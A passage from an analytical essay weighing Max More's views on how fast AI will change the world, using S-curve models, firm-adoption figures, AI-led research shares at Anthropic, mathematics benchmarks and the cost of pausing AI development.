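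An S-curve starts slowly, steepens, and flattens out as it approaches a ceiling. The usual equation for it is the logistic:

d*x*/d*t* = *r* *x* (1 − *x*/*K*)

Here *x* is the share of people or firms using the technology, *K* is the largest share that will ever use it, and *r* sets the speed. While *x* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, because new users come from contact with existing ones and there are still plenty of people to persuade. Growth is fastest when *x* reaches half of *K*, then slows because the remaining people are fewer and harder to convince.

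Kurzweil pictures progress as exponential. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring more like 20,000 years of progress than 100. One way to reach that figure is to double the rate of progress every ten years and count each decade at its final rate. The total is then 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years at the pace of the year 2000, and half of it comes from the last decade. If the doubling stopped in 2050 and progress stayed at 32 times the original pace, the century would contain only 2,220 years of progress. That would still be astonishing, but it is about a ninth of Kurzweil's figure, even though the first fifty years would be the same in both cases.

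Nobody can tell an S-curve from an exponential by its early part alone. Kurzweil answers that engineers start a new technology when an old one levels off, and that a series of S-curves can together make an exponential. He may be right about computing power, but More's claim is about the use of AI, which has a ceiling because a firm that already relies on AI for everything has no further uses to adopt.

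### How fast firms are taking it up

On the same question from the US Census Bureau, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). That is steady growth, not an explosion. Fitting the curves above to these two figures gives very different futures:

| Assumption | When growth in adoption is fastest | Share of firms five years later |
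|---|---|---|
| Exponential | It never slows, until it hits 100% | 99% |
| S-curve, ceiling of 100% | After a little over three years | 65% |
| S-curve, ceiling of 60% | After 15 months | 51% |
| S-curve, ceiling of 30% | Already past | 30% |

Two data points are too few to choose among these rows, and the table is only a guide to what More's S-curve would mean. But none of the rows seems to describe a world that changes within weeks. The Census figure counts a firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a firm that has handed its accounts over to AI, so depth of use may be growing faster or slower than the number of users.

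AI is more likely to have fast effects in software, because programmers adopted it early and have no factories to rebuild. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). This is close to More's 1998 prediction that the slow parts of a joint process would set the pace.

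Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the size of those slow parts. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast but releases come only 1.3 times as fast, about 64% of the work behind a release must be work that AI doesn't speed up, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by no more than about 56%. This estimate favors More's argument, because a 180% increase is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have been worthless. It also assumes that the other 64% stays as slow as it is now, but AI can test software and draft specifications too, so that share could fall.

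The result for downloads is more informative, because downloads depend on what people want and how much time they have, and no programming tool changes either. More's forecast about diffusion has therefore held up well so far.

### How fast laboratories are automating their own work

Change has been much faster in AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That share grew more than 26-fold in six months, whereas American firms' use of AI grew by about a fifth in eight months.

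The figure needs some care because Claude works under human supervision even where it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic sells AI, so it has reason to be pleased by a high number, and because it has called for a slower pace, it may also have reason to sound an alarm. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't make the whole laboratory much faster. If the tasks Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, the laboratory would work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to lead half the work to double the laboratory's pace in this way.

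That agrees with the other evidence from inside. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026. The same month, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops from AI to better AI were not yet self-sustaining. A loop sustains itself when each improvement helps bring about another at least as large. If every round makes the system 10% better, it is ten times better after 25 rounds. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, the system never becomes three times better.

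In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued that it takes implausible assumptions about growth to conclude that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He was answering leading philosophical defenders of the idea, including David Chalmers. More's version of this objection is more cautious, since he doubted only that the jump would be immediate.

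So far the 2026 evidence supports More here too, but it is much less secure than the evidence on diffusion. "Not yet" describes only one month. A share that rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year could pass 50% while people still disagree about what the 26% meant. More's first four brakes would hardly slow it, because the laboratory is its own customer.

How AI's progress looks therefore depends heavily on the observer's situation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked in May how to get his mind right with "living through the singularity". In Import AI's *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), he describes rival companies and countries developing a powerful technology at breakneck speed with no coordinated global slowdown, which he calls "not an ideal situation". The owner of a firm that has never used AI could look at the same month and see nothing unusual,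 and both descriptions would be accurate.

### Language models and the results in mathematics

More doubted language models before his talk with Prisco. Readers of the August 2025 essay had already written in to agree with him about the models, and one joked about Gary Marcus, the best-known sceptic on the subject. Results in mathematics since then have made the broadest form of that doubt harder to hold.

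FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of math problems for testing AI. When Epoch introduced the hardest tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the set in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores come from slightly different tests, but the corrections can't account for a difference that large. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI admits that results without such a proof could contain errors.

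In 1998 More expected even a very fast human-level mind to struggle with long chains of reasoning. That expectation looks wrong for mathematics. In the May conversation, he and Prisco acknowledged AI's help with mathematical proofs as one of the wonders of the present, but that was months before the two results above.

Mathematics is also the subject least affected by the brakes More describes. A proof needs no factory, patient or permit. A computer can quickly check an attempt in Lean, so a system can get through an enormous amount of trial and error in a short time. Ageing research is nearly the opposite. Testing whether a drug lengthens life takes two or three years in mice and decades in people. Even a system that was the best mathematician in the world could spend most of an ageing project waiting for results. So More can be right that language models won't soon cure ageing, even if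 he is underestimating how well they reason.

He may also be right that language models will never become superintelligent, but that might matter less than he thinks. According to Mindplex, some participants in the January debate saw them as tools for building a successor that might not look like a language model. A few hoped for a "white box", a machine that reasons like a scientist in a way people can inspect. If a language model can do much of the research that leads to a better design, the limits of its own design are no reason to expect a long delay. Anthropic's 26% is a better guide to how much of that research it can do than any argument about predicting the next word.

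### Slow change and the price of a pause

In the same January debate, More stressed the danger of *not* using artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He said that everyone is dying of ageing and that AGI could help. By May he was telling Prisco that present systems would not solve ageing soon. He also recommended biostasis, his preferred name for cryonics, as a "Plan A" emergency fund because medical breakthroughs might not arrive in time for people now alive. These positions may seem contradictory, since a few months' delay should hardly matter if AI is going to change medicine slowly.

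The suspicion is mostly mistaken about adoption. Suppose a treatment will eventually save *N* lives a year, and doctors take it up along an S-curve. If the AI that discovers it arrives *d* years later, the whole curve shifts by *d* years. The number of lives lost is the area between the two curves, which is *d* × *N* whether doctors take five years to adopt the treatment or fifty. Slow adoption postpones the loss and spreads it over a longer time, but doesn't reduce it unless another treatment comes along first.

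The result is different if something else would have held the treatment up anyway. If an AI could find a drug in 2035 but no hospital would be ready to test it until 2038, a delay of up to three years in finding it would not make patients wait any longer. A queue of untested drugs would have the same effect. The harm from a delay therefore depends on whether institutions can prepare while the technology is missing or begin to change only once they have it. The factory owners rearranged their floors long after they had bought the motors. More's account of organisations also suggests that they change only after the technology arrives, and in this respect his belief in slow change is consistent with his complaint about delay.

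His doubt about language models does more to weaken the medical argument against a pause. If there is just a one-in-ten chance that they, or something people build with them, would have sped up medicine, the expected loss from pausing their training is a tenth of what it would be if that were certain. More can reply that the same doubt shrinks the danger, since a machine that never becomes superintelligent won't overpower anybody. That is correct, and if both the cure and the catastrophe depend on superintelligence, the one-in-ten chance reduces both equally and cancels out of the comparison. The ordinary losses from a pause would remain, such as lost products and the expense of inspections. So his doubt is a decent reason to call a pause unnecessary, but he can't combine it with the claim that a pause would be a medical disaster.

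Slow change might also support More's opposition to a pause more directly, by giving people time to notice trouble and respond. But a pause restricts the training of new systems, while the best evidence that change is slow concerns the use of existing ones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* agrees with More that institutions are slow but draws the opposite lesson. It argues that if AI speeds up research, problems will arrive faster than human institutions were designed to handle, and there won't be time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". A slow legislature slows progress only if laboratories have to wait for it, and otherwise it just responds late.

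More's question in August about keeping accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion suggests a narrower restraint than the one in the 2023 letter. Governments or companies could limit only how far a laboratory lets its AI systems design their successors without people, and leave the use of AI alone. This would interfere with few of the uses More cares about, and it would act where his other brakes are weakest. There is no sign that he has proposed it, and it would be hard to enforce because a system that designs its successor can also fix ordinary bugs. But it fits his question better than a general pause or no pause.

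Newer proposals call for a much longer delay than six months. In July, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group known for a grim forecast it published in 2025, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can slow the research so that the world is ready, but cannot prevent superintelligence. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, some 620 million people whom AI could have saved would die during the delay, on the most generous assumption about what AI could cure. By the calculation used for the six-month pause, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by nearly eight percentage points to offset those deaths. More's best guess in 2002 was that his surge would come around the middle of the century. If he still believes that, a rule against superintelligence before 2040 would probably delay it very little.
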